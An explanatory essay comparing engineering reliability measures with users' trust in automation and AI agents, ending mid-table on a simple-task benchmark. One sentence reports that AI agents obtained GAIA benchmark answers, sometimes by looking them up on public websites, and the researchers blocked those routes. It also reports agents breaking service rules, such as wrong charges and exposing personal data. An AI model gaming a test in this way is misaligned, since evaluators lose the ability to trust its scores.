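# Reliability as Engineers Measure It and as Users Perceive It

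## What engineers and users mean by reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period, or on a stated number of demands, under stated conditions. People who work with a system use the word more loosely. For example, a hospital might buy a program that turns doctors' dictation into drug orders. The engineer who tested it calls it reliable because it got 98 of every 100 orders right on several thousand recordings from a quiet room. A doctor calls it reliable because it has worked all week, and means that the order now on the screen will be right. The engineer is describing a rate over many orders, not judging this one, and the rate is of little use to the doctor who has to sign it.

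Suppose the program gets only 90 orders in 100 right on a noisy ward. The chance of ten correct orders in a row is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so a doctor who has seen ten correct orders in a row has learned rather little. The engineer's 98% doesn't help either, because the engineer measured it in the quiet room. A reliability figure's *operating conditions* are the inputs, environment, users and software version it was measured with, and the figure doesn't measure reliability under other conditions.

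The dictation program is an *aid*, meaning an automated system that advises, warns or acts while a person keeps some responsibility for the result. The *user* is anyone who works with or supervises such a system, pilots and plant operators included. On the ward, the aid's measured reliability is 90%. Its *perceived reliability* is the doctor's own estimate of how often it is right, say 99%. Perceived minus measured reliability gives the *reliability gap*, here plus 9 percentage points; a positive gap means that the user thinks too well of the system. A user whose estimate matches the measured figure has a *calibrated belief*. (Some AI systems attach a probability to their own answers. If the answers marked 80% turn out right 80% of the time, the system has *calibrated confidence*, which is a different thing from a user's calibrated belief.)

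*Reliance* means that the doctor follows the aid's advice or leaves work to it unchecked. One could measure it here as the share of orders the doctor signs without reading. There is no reason for that share to equal the aid's reliability. If the program is 90% reliable and the drugs are dangerous, the doctor should probably read every order.

Users also weigh failures differently from engineers. In a reliability figure, every failure of the same kind counts equally. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. Trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded, and it fell further when the participant's final answer was also wrong. Two people who saw the aid make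 the same mistakes could therefore end up trusting it to different degrees.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is broader than perceived reliability. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Earlier writers had used the word to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or even the risky act itself. Lee and See organised these meanings using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, perceived reliability is a belief, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

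Lee and See sort the beliefs that trust is based on into performance (what the system does, including how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A new user has not yet seen the system perform, so trust on the first day may rest entirely on the claims in its manual.

Trust and reliance can change independently. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to set it up. A tired doctor may sign more orders unread at midnight than at noon without trusting the program any more. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, operators who doubted their own manual skill were more inclined to leave the work to the machine.

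A design change can affect users' trust in a system without affecting how they use it. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) tested simulated smart homes in which one component became steadily less reliable. When all the components shared one voice, participants' trust in all of them changed, but when there were four voices, only the failing component lost trust. The number of voices made no difference to how participants used the system, although a trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that it did.

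Telling people the measured figures doesn't settle what they do, either. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs and saw an aid's answer only after giving their own. The students then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for the aid's correct decisions or their own on ten random trials. Among those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

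### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for good and bad reliance on automation come from *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people work with automated systems. Their neutral term, *use*, means an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an unsigned 2026 summary of the paper, says that operators typically hand over a task when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves to do it by hand.

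*Misuse* means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. In the paper's example, people in a flight simulator were busy with other tasks and missed engine faults that the automation had failed to catch. In research on automation, the word usually describes an honest user who thinks the system is working, whereas writers on AI safety often use it for deliberate harm, such as using a chatbot to commit fraud.

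Two narrower terms belong under misuse. *Complacency* is monitoring a system too rarely, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. *Automation bias* is relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Dzindolet and colleagues open with a case that fits the second term. In December 1995, the crew of an airliner descending toward Cali, Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer. The computer listed a similarly named beacon at Bogotá first, though strictly it had not broken down. The crew took the top item as the answer, and the aircraft turned off course and hit a mountain.

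*Disuse* is relying on a system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Riley trace it mostly to warning systems, which can *miss* a real event or raise a *false alarm* when there is none. In their example, an operator who has heard too many false alarms ignores the next one or disconnects the device.

*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. The unsigned summary mentions a transit operator whose policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a train collision. Drivers under such a policy have to rely on the automation completely, whatever they believe about it, so a survey of their trust would miss the problem.

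Dzindolet and colleagues give a standard for judging whether someone relies on an aid "more than its reliability warrants". A rational person relies on an aid when doing so gives the best balance of gains and losses. Failing to rely on it then is disuse, and relying on it when one would do better alone is misuse. The same behaviour can therefore be right for one user and wrong for another. Suppose all errors are equally harmful and checking adds nothing. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone should then follow an aid that is right 80% of the time. For someone who would be right 95% of the time alone, following it is misuse, even if that person knows the 80% figure exactly and the reliability gap is zero.

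### Whether trust fits the system

Lee and See give three tests of whether a person's trust suits a system. One is *calibration*, the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. If a lane-keeping system loses the lane every few miles, a driver who relies on it and stops watching the road fails this test by trusting it too much.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three aids are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a user estimates 79%, 80% and 81%. The average gap is zero, but the estimates span only 2 points while the actual rates span 20, so the user will see little reason to prefer the best aid to the worst. Another user who estimates 50%, 60% and 70% has excellent resolution but underestimates each aid by 20 points. The average gap across several systems therefore doesn't measure how well a user distinguishes between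 them.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A user with high functional specificity might accept an AI assistant's translations but check its legal citations. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts the lane-keeping system less while snow covers the road markings. Trust was functionally specific in the process-control experiments that Lee and See reviewed, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lopez found the opposite in a single-voice smart home. Lee and See hold that specificity depends on people's goals and the information they get, which would explain both findings.

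Calibration is difficult to measure with trust ratings because a rating of 7 out of 10 is not a belief that the system is right 70% of the time, so one cannot subtract reliability from it. The reliability gap therefore uses perceived reliability, which has the same unit as measured reliability, instead of trust. A 1998 model that Dzindolet and colleagues describe avoids the difficulty by defining trust as the perceived probability that the system will perform in a given situation. This definition makes the arithmetic easy but leaves out process and purpose.

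### From cockpits to AI assistants

The research began with worries about complacent pilots. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied aviation safety, described complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". In 1987 Bonnie Muir drew on the psychology of trust between people to propose that operators trust a machine if it is predictable and dependable and if they have faith in how it will behave in new situations. Muir expected trust to fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. John Lee and Neville Moray tested such ideas in 1992 and 1994 with a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice.

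Yang and colleagues describe the 1992 procedure, in which participants ran two pumps and a heater for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Participants could set each device to automatic or manual control. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at both faults.

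Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial from trust on the trial before, the plant's output and the presence of a fault. In simplified form:

T(t) = a·T(t−1) + b·P(t) − c·F(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's output, and F is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how long earlier trials affect trust. If a were 0.8 and a fault lowered trust by 2 points, the loss would still be 1.6 points on the next trial and about 0.7 points five trials after the fault. Lee and See connect this lag with temporal specificity. The longer the lag lasts, the more a user's trust reflects how the system used to be.

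Trust did not recover fully even when the automation improved. A likely reason, in Lee and See's account, is that an operator who distrusts the automatic controller and runs a pump by hand can no longer watch the controller do the job, and so misses the evidence that might have corrected the distrust. High trust can also sustain itself. In two experiments with a simulated process, reported in *Trust in automation Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it, which leaves them less likely to notice a fault.

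Later work, including *Trust, self-confidence, and operators adaptation to automation* (Lee and Moray, 1994), added self-confidence to the model. People tended toward manual control when they trusted themselves and distrusted the controller, and toward automatic control when the reverse was true. In one experiment, Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), found that a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's standing bias, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the plant's three automatic controllers.

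Those percentages are weaker evidence that trust drives reliance than they appear to be. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that participants in these experiments rarely changed their allocation within a session, even after a failure. Some preferred manual control and others automatic, and they mostly kept to that preference. A model that includes each person's bias will fit such people well, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of trust.

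Researchers have since applied the same vocabulary to AI assistants, in work such as *In ChatGPT they trust*, a study of university students published in December 2025. Specificity is harder to achieve with an assistant than with a pump controller, which has one job. An assistant takes requests on almost any subject and may be far better at some than at others, so a single trust rating has to cover all of them.

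Helping people rely on a system the right amount requires first measuring its reliability under the conditions in which they will use it, and then measuring their beliefs about it, which can't be checked without the first measurement. The right level of reliance depends on the system's reliability, how well the user would do alone, and the consequences of each kind of error. Once that level is set, one can test whether people rely on the system too much or too little. Attempts to correct their reliance must wait for the result, because a warning that helps people who rely too much will do further harm where people already rely too little.

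## Measuring how reliable a machine is

To measure reliability, an engineer defines what counts as a failure, states the operating conditions, measures how much the system has been used, estimates the failure rate and says how uncertain the estimate is. The order matters because the later calculations won't show that a failure was badly defined or that use wasn't measured.

A wrong dose is clearly a failure of the dictation program, but when the program rejects a recording and asks the user to repeat it, testers must decide whether the rejection also counts as a failure. A tester who counts rejections will report a lower reliability than one who doesn't, from the same recordings. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, defines failure broadly, as a part no longer functioning as intended, whether it stops working or does the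 wrong thing.

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems also classify failures by their consequences. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, calls a failure dangerous if it could leave the system unable to do its protective job, and safe otherwise. A gas valve sticking open is a dangerous failure. If the valve closes when there is no leak, the failure counts as safe, even though it stops the plant.

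The definition of reliability has to cover the whole system, including people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed.

The FAA expects a manufacturer to show that equipment works throughout the aircraft's normal operating range, including turbulence and lightning outside the aircraft and vibration, heat and leaking fluids inside it. Conditions in service should be no harsher than those in the test. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an AI system may no longer hold once someone changes the model, prompts or tools, and that the affected parts then need retesting.

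*Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, measured in hours, miles or *demands* (occasions on which the system has to act). Failure counts mean little without it. If one product has twelve reported failures in 6 million uses and another has three in 30,000, the second fails 50 times as often. Pan and colleagues find that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, so most of them can't be turned into failure rates.

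The choice of unit also affects a reliability figure. The FAA uses an average per flight hour, normally the chance of the failure on a typical flight divided by the length of that flight in hours. If a landing-gear fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each landing, its rate is one in a million per hour on one-hour flights and one in ten million per hour on ten-hour flights, although passengers face the same danger at each landing.

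The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. If a hospital tests the dictation program on the ward and finds 20 wrong orders in 200, the estimate is 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%; intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. In the quiet room, 60 wrong orders in 3,000 would give an estimate of 2%, with an interval from about 1.5% to 2.6%. The larger test has the narrower interval, but it estimates the failure rate in the quiet room, and the hospital needs to know the rate on the ward.

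### Failure rates and survival

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers write the failure rate as λ, the number of failures per hour. Five failures in 50,000 hours of running give a λ of 0.0001. The reciprocal, 1/λ, is the *mean time between failures* (MTBF), here 10,000 hours. (For items that are not repaired, the term is mean time to failure.) With only five failures, the 95% interval for this mean is wide, from roughly 4,300 to 31,000 hours.

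If λ is constant, the machine has a 99.99% chance of getting through any given hour, however old it is. Its chance of getting through 1,000 hours in a row is 0.9999 to the 1,000th power, or about 90%. For 10,000 hours the chance is about 37%. The general formula for the probability of surviving to time t is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Nearly two in three machines therefore fail before they reach the mean. Half fail within about 6,900 hours, and a minority of long-lived machines raise the mean.

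Mean time between failures (MTBF) describes how often machines fail during their working years, before wear sets in, not how long each one will last. A data sheet might correctly give an MTBF of 500,000 hours, which is 57 years, for a fan that will wear out within ten. A thousand such fans running for a year accumulate 8.76 million hours, so a buyer should expect 17 or 18 failures in that year.

According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the exponential distribution behind this formula is the only one with a constant failure rate. It describes the flat middle of the "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate starts high because some units have manufacturing defects, settles for a long period, and rises again as parts wear out. *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, recommends the Weibull distribution because it is flexible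 enough to describe all three phases. The Weibull formula is R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k), where η sets the time scale. The failure rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1.

The choice makes a large difference even when the mean is the same. A machine with a mean life of 10,000 hours that mostly fails through wear, with k equal to 3, has a 99.9% chance of surviving its first 1,000 hours, compared with 90% under a constant rate. Its chance of reaching 20,000 hours is about 0.3%, compared with 13.5%. Someone who assumed a constant rate would distrust the machine when it was new and keep it in service too long. The assumption is most doubtful for old equipment, and USACE notes that machinery due for major rehabilitation is usually in the flat or rising part of the curve.

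A constant failure rate can be wrong for software too, even though software doesn't wear out. Many software faults cause what Rausand calls *systematic failures*, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake and stop only when someone changes the design or procedure. If a speech-recognition program gets one drug name wrong, it will get it wrong every time. Its failure rate depends on how often doctors prescribe that drug, which may change suddenly when a new ward starts using the program.

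### Availability and failure on demand

*Availability* is the share of time that a system is in working order. For a repairable machine, it equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean repair time. A machine that runs for 10,000 hours on average between failures and takes 100 hours to repair is available 99% of the time. A machine that fails every 10 hours on average and restarts in six minutes has the same availability. But the first machine has a 99.9% chance of finishing a job that needs 10 uninterrupted hours, while the second has only a 37% chance, so its users could reasonably call it unreliable.

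Protective equipment, such as a fire pump, sits idle most of the time, so engineers often rate it by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it won't work when needed. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses this measure for safety systems that have to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

An idle pump can break without anyone noticing. Engineers look for such hidden faults with a *proof test*, which means running the pump on purpose at regular intervals. A fault that appears at a random moment will stay hidden for half the interval on average, so when failures are rare

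probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test once a year, the pump will fail on about 1 demand in 230. Monthly tests of the same pump reduce that to about 1 in 2,700. Maintenance is therefore one of the operating conditions, and the figure stops applying if the plant skips its tests.

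### Series, parallel and common causes

Components are in *series* if the system needs all of them. When they fail independently, their reliabilities multiply. For example, if the dictation program needs a microphone, a network, a speech model and a link to the pharmacy, and each works 99% of the time, the program works about 96% of the time. With 100 such components, it would work only about 37% of the time.

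Components are in *parallel* if any one of them is enough to keep the machine working. If they fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two pumps that each fail on 1 demand in 100 will both fail on 1 in 10,000.

That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a power cut or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Shared causes then disable both on 1 demand in 1,000, and separate failures on the same demand add less than a tenth to that. The pair's chance of failing is therefore about eleven times the figure obtained by simple multiplication. A third pump with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

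The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010) publishes a method for estimating the effect of common causes on hardware. The FAA is stricter. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is very unlikely. Failures can also share a cause when several AI agents check one another's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so one cannot simply multiply their separate failure rates.

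A person who checks an aid is also, in theory, a parallel component. If the dictation program gets 10% of orders wrong and the doctor catches 90% of the errors, 1% of orders should still be wrong. But the noise that causes the program's errors may also distract the doctor, and a doctor who has come to trust the program may read less carefully. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, it asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time.

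### Two safety targets

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually known as IEC 61508, covers the electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial processes. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Rausand reproduces the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
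|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

For a single system, IEC accepts no claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours, because it considers these rates the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. These figures are also the lower limits of the SIL 4 bands.

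In aviation, the target depends on how bad the outcome would be. The FAA limits the probability of a *major* failure condition, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, to the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For a *hazardous* one, which might seriously injure a few people, the limit is 10⁻⁷. For a *catastrophic* one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, it is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. These limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the catastrophic limit.

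The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, explains where it came from. Regulators wanted no more than one serious accident from system failures in ten million flight hours, but nobody could check a design against that total without first analysing every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the document's word, that an aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of the total risk.

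Secondary sources often omit these details. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures, among other things, how consistently AI agents perform when they repeat a task. One of its tables gives the aviation target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A reader could easily take that as a limit for the whole aircraft, which would be about 100 times too strict. The same table lists SIL 4 as requiring a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which is the lower end of the SIL 4 band for failures on demand.

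Neither target is a measured failure rate. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be calculated, and lets manufacturers treat the target as met if they have followed all of the standard's requirements. The FAA treats a calculation that meets the limit as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. The integrity levels also leave out safe failures, so a SIL 3 shutdown system could stop a plant every month for no reason, and its operators might well call it unreliable.

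### What testing can prove

Even a perfect test result leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a system fails on a fraction p of its trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p) to the nth power. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to

p = 3/n

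After 300 orders without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. It would need 3,000 orders without an error to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A single error in those 3,000 orders would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

The rule also works for hours. Demonstrating the aviation target by flying would take three billion hours without the failure in question, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. The FAA therefore relies on analysis, with tests of particular failure effects where needed. For highly integrated systems, which may be impossible to test exhaustively, it also accepts evidence of disciplined development.

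The trials have to be independent and representative of actual use. Playing the same 30 recordings ten times doesn't amount to 300 trials, since a program that handles a recording correctly once will probably do so again. Picking the best of several test results can also mislead. Suppose a company tests ten versions on 300 orders each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 40%, so that score would be weak evidence that the version's failure rate is below 1%.

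A user's own experience is a much smaller test. A system that is 99.9% reliable has a 95% chance of getting through 50 uses without a failure, and one that is 99% reliable has a 61% chance. If a user initially thought they were equally likely to have either system, 50 uses without a failure should raise their estimate that they have the better one to only 61%. By the 3/n rule, those 50 uses exclude only failure rates above about 6%. Telling 99.9% from 99% takes hundreds of uses. Over 500 uses, the better system has a 61% chance of no failures, while the worse one has a chance of less than 1%.

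If 100 doctors each dictate 50 orders to a program that is 99% reliable, about 60 will see no errors and about 40 will see at least one. The two groups could form quite different opinions of the same program, and both would be reasonable given what they saw. Doctors may have even less evidence than this, because those who sign orders without reading them won't know about most of the errors.

### Warning systems

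A single reliability figure is particularly misleading for a warning system because it lumps misses and false alarms together. The *hit rate* is the share of events for which the alarm sounds. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of occasions without an event on which it sounds. The *base rate* is how often the event occurs.

A monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate will give mostly false alarms if the condition it checks for is present only 1% of the time. In 10,000 checks, the alarm will sound for 90 of the 100 real events and on 990 of the 9,900 uneventful checks, so only about 8% of the 1,080 alarms will be true. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since the condition is present in only about 1 in 900 of the checks without one.

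The monitor gives the right result on 90% of all checks, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. A device that never made a sound would score 99%. Nurses who answer the alarm are calculating a different fraction from the same record. They will find a real problem about one time in twelve, and might conclude that the monitor hardly works.

Most warning systems work by computing some score, such as the amount of smoke in the air, and sounding when it passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more real events and causes more false alarms. *Sensitivity* is how well the score separates real events from everything else, wherever the threshold lies. The usual measure, written d′, is the distance between the average score with an event and the average score without one, in standard deviations. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, then

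d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For 85% hits and 10% false alarms, that is 1.04 − (−1.28), or 2.32.

*A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, describes four alarms designed for an experiment with a simulated mine, all with this same sensitivity but with different thresholds. (One table in the paper gives the first alarm's hit rate as 97%, but the 91% in the text is much closer to the stated d′.) The last two columns below show what each alarm would do over 10,000 checks with a base rate of 1%.

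| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 1,576 | 6% |
| 85% | 10% | 1,075 | 8% |
| 75% | 5% | 570 | 13% |
| 67% | 3% | 364 | 18% |

The alarm at the bottom of the table sounds less than a quarter as often as the one at the top, and each of its warnings is three times as likely to be true. However, it misses 33 of the 100 real events, compared with 9 for the top one. No engineering measure can determine which is better, because that depends on the harm from a miss, the burden of answering a false alarm, and whether people keep answering after many false ones. A designer can reduce both misses and false alarms only by improving the alarm's sensitivity, for instance with a better sensor.

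Developers often test a warning system on a collection in which half the cases are real events, because a realistic collection would contain too few. A monitor that detects 90% of real events and raises false alarms in 10% of other cases will look excellent on this test, where nine in ten of its alarms are true. In a hospital where 1% of checks are real events, only about 8% of its alarms would be true, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same. Reports of the share of true alarms should therefore include the base rate, which is the proportion of cases that are real events.

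## Measuring how reliable an AI system is

AI developers usually publish a model's accuracy on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right scores 90%. A user learns much less from this score than from the dictation program's 90%, which came from orders dictated on the ward itself. Benchmark designers choose the tasks, often because they are hard. Most scores come from one attempt at each task, so they don't show whether the model would succeed at the same task again. They cover no period or number of demands, and often nobody states the conditions under which they should hold. All failures also count equally, so, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a harmless formatting error lowers accuracy as much as a deleted file.

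### Two agents with the same accuracy

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Suppose two agents each get 90% of tasks right. The first always fails the same 10% of tasks and always succeeds at the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task. A benchmark that runs each task once would rate them equally.

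Running each task several times separates them. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, Rabanser and colleagues define its *outcome consistency* on that task as

(2p − 1)²

and average this over all tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For the first agent, p is 1 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the tenth, so its outcome consistency is 1. For the second, p is 0.9 on every task, which gives 0.8², or 0.64.

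Another measure is *all-of-k success*, the chance that an agent gets a task right k times in a row. For eight runs of a randomly chosen task, the first agent's chance is 90%, because it always gets nine tasks in ten right. The second agent's chance is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%.

Users of the first agent can learn what it can't do and give that work to someone else. The second agent's failures follow no pattern, so its users can't learn from experience which results to check. Trying again does help with the second agent, though. If users can recognise a bad result, such as code that won't run, two attempts give them a 99% chance of at least one good result, while the first agent's chance stays at 90% however often they try.

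### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries, and found four recurring concerns. *Consistency* is whether a system behaves the same way each time, and *robustness* is whether it keeps working when conditions change. *Predictability* is whether people can tell when it will fail, and *safety* is how much harm its failures cause. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

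The consistency metrics cover the agent's actions and use of resources as well as its outcomes. One metric compares the kinds of action the agent took on different runs of a task. Another compares the order of those actions by counting the changes needed to turn one run's list into another's. The resource metric uses the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. If the standard deviations of cost, time and the number of calls to other software are each half the mean, the score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

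Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 20% to 18%. Tool faults, reformatted data and reworded instructions each have a separate robustness score.

The predictability metrics use the agent's stated confidence in its own result. One is for calibrated confidence, defined earlier. Another, *discrimination*, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that is right on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives no clue to which results are wrong. The third metric, based on the Brier score used in forecasting, rewards both qualities:

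1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

To score safety, the team multiplies the average severity of the agent's violations by the probability that it breaks a rule, such as never changing a booking without the customer's consent. They then subtract the result from 1. Each violation has a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. The team leaves safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that does catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks and behaves safely on the rest would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its average. An agent that committed a minor violation on 4% of tasks would get the same safety score. The team reports safety separately and treats any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

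### How 15 models scored

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, and the team used 165 of its questions, which require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

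Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the models' randomness to zero where the developer allowed it, but small differences in how servers do arithmetic still cause variation. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions full of typos and abbreviations like those of real users, with tools that sometimes failed, and with changed date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge from records of the agents' actions which rules they had broken and how badly.

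The agents' accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, but their overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

The scales account for part of that contrast. Every agent scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so this third of the overall score had little room to rise. Running each task only five times also inflates the scores of inconsistent agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should have an outcome consistency of 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because many of its sets of five runs would by chance have mostly successes or mostly failures. The second agent in the example above would score about 0.71 instead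 of 0.64.

Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. Agents varied less in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

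Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The most accurate agent on the dashboard gets 80% of tasks right but has a discrimination score of only 0.54. An office that sent this agent's least confident results to a human checker would catch only slightly more errors than if it picked results at random.

Rewording the instructions hurt some agents much more than others, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents handled tool faults almost perfectly, but the test was milder than it sounds from the 20% of calls that triggered a fault. In the published pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would end in a lasting failure.

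Fourteen of the 15 agents have safety scores of 0.90 or more, mainly because violations were rare. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The team describes most violations as low or moderate in severity. However, it gives its middle weight to violations rated "high" on the judging model's scale, such as exposing personal data. For ten of the agents, the average violation had at least that weight.

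The team acknowledges that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, that it tried only one set of connecting software on each, and that the judging model may be unreliable. τ-bench is also small, with 26 tasks. The published scores replace those in an earlier draft, which used a mistaken formula that gave zero consistency to every task whose outcomes were not all the same. The team had also found that agents could get the GAIA answers, in some cases by looking them up on public websites, and blocked the routes it found.

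Newer models have replaced all 15, so the scores describe agents that few people would now choose. The methods remain useful, and researchers at Google have applied one of them, all-of-k success, to newer models.

### Getting simple tasks right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model attempted each prompt six times.

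The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 successes out of 16. The team estimates it from the six attempts at each prompt. If a model got a prompt right five times out of six, four attempts picked at random from those six have a one in three chance of all being correct.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 86% on the strict measure. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the score each model would get on the strict measure if its failures were spread randomly over all attempts.

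| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, 4 out of 4 | Whole family, 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
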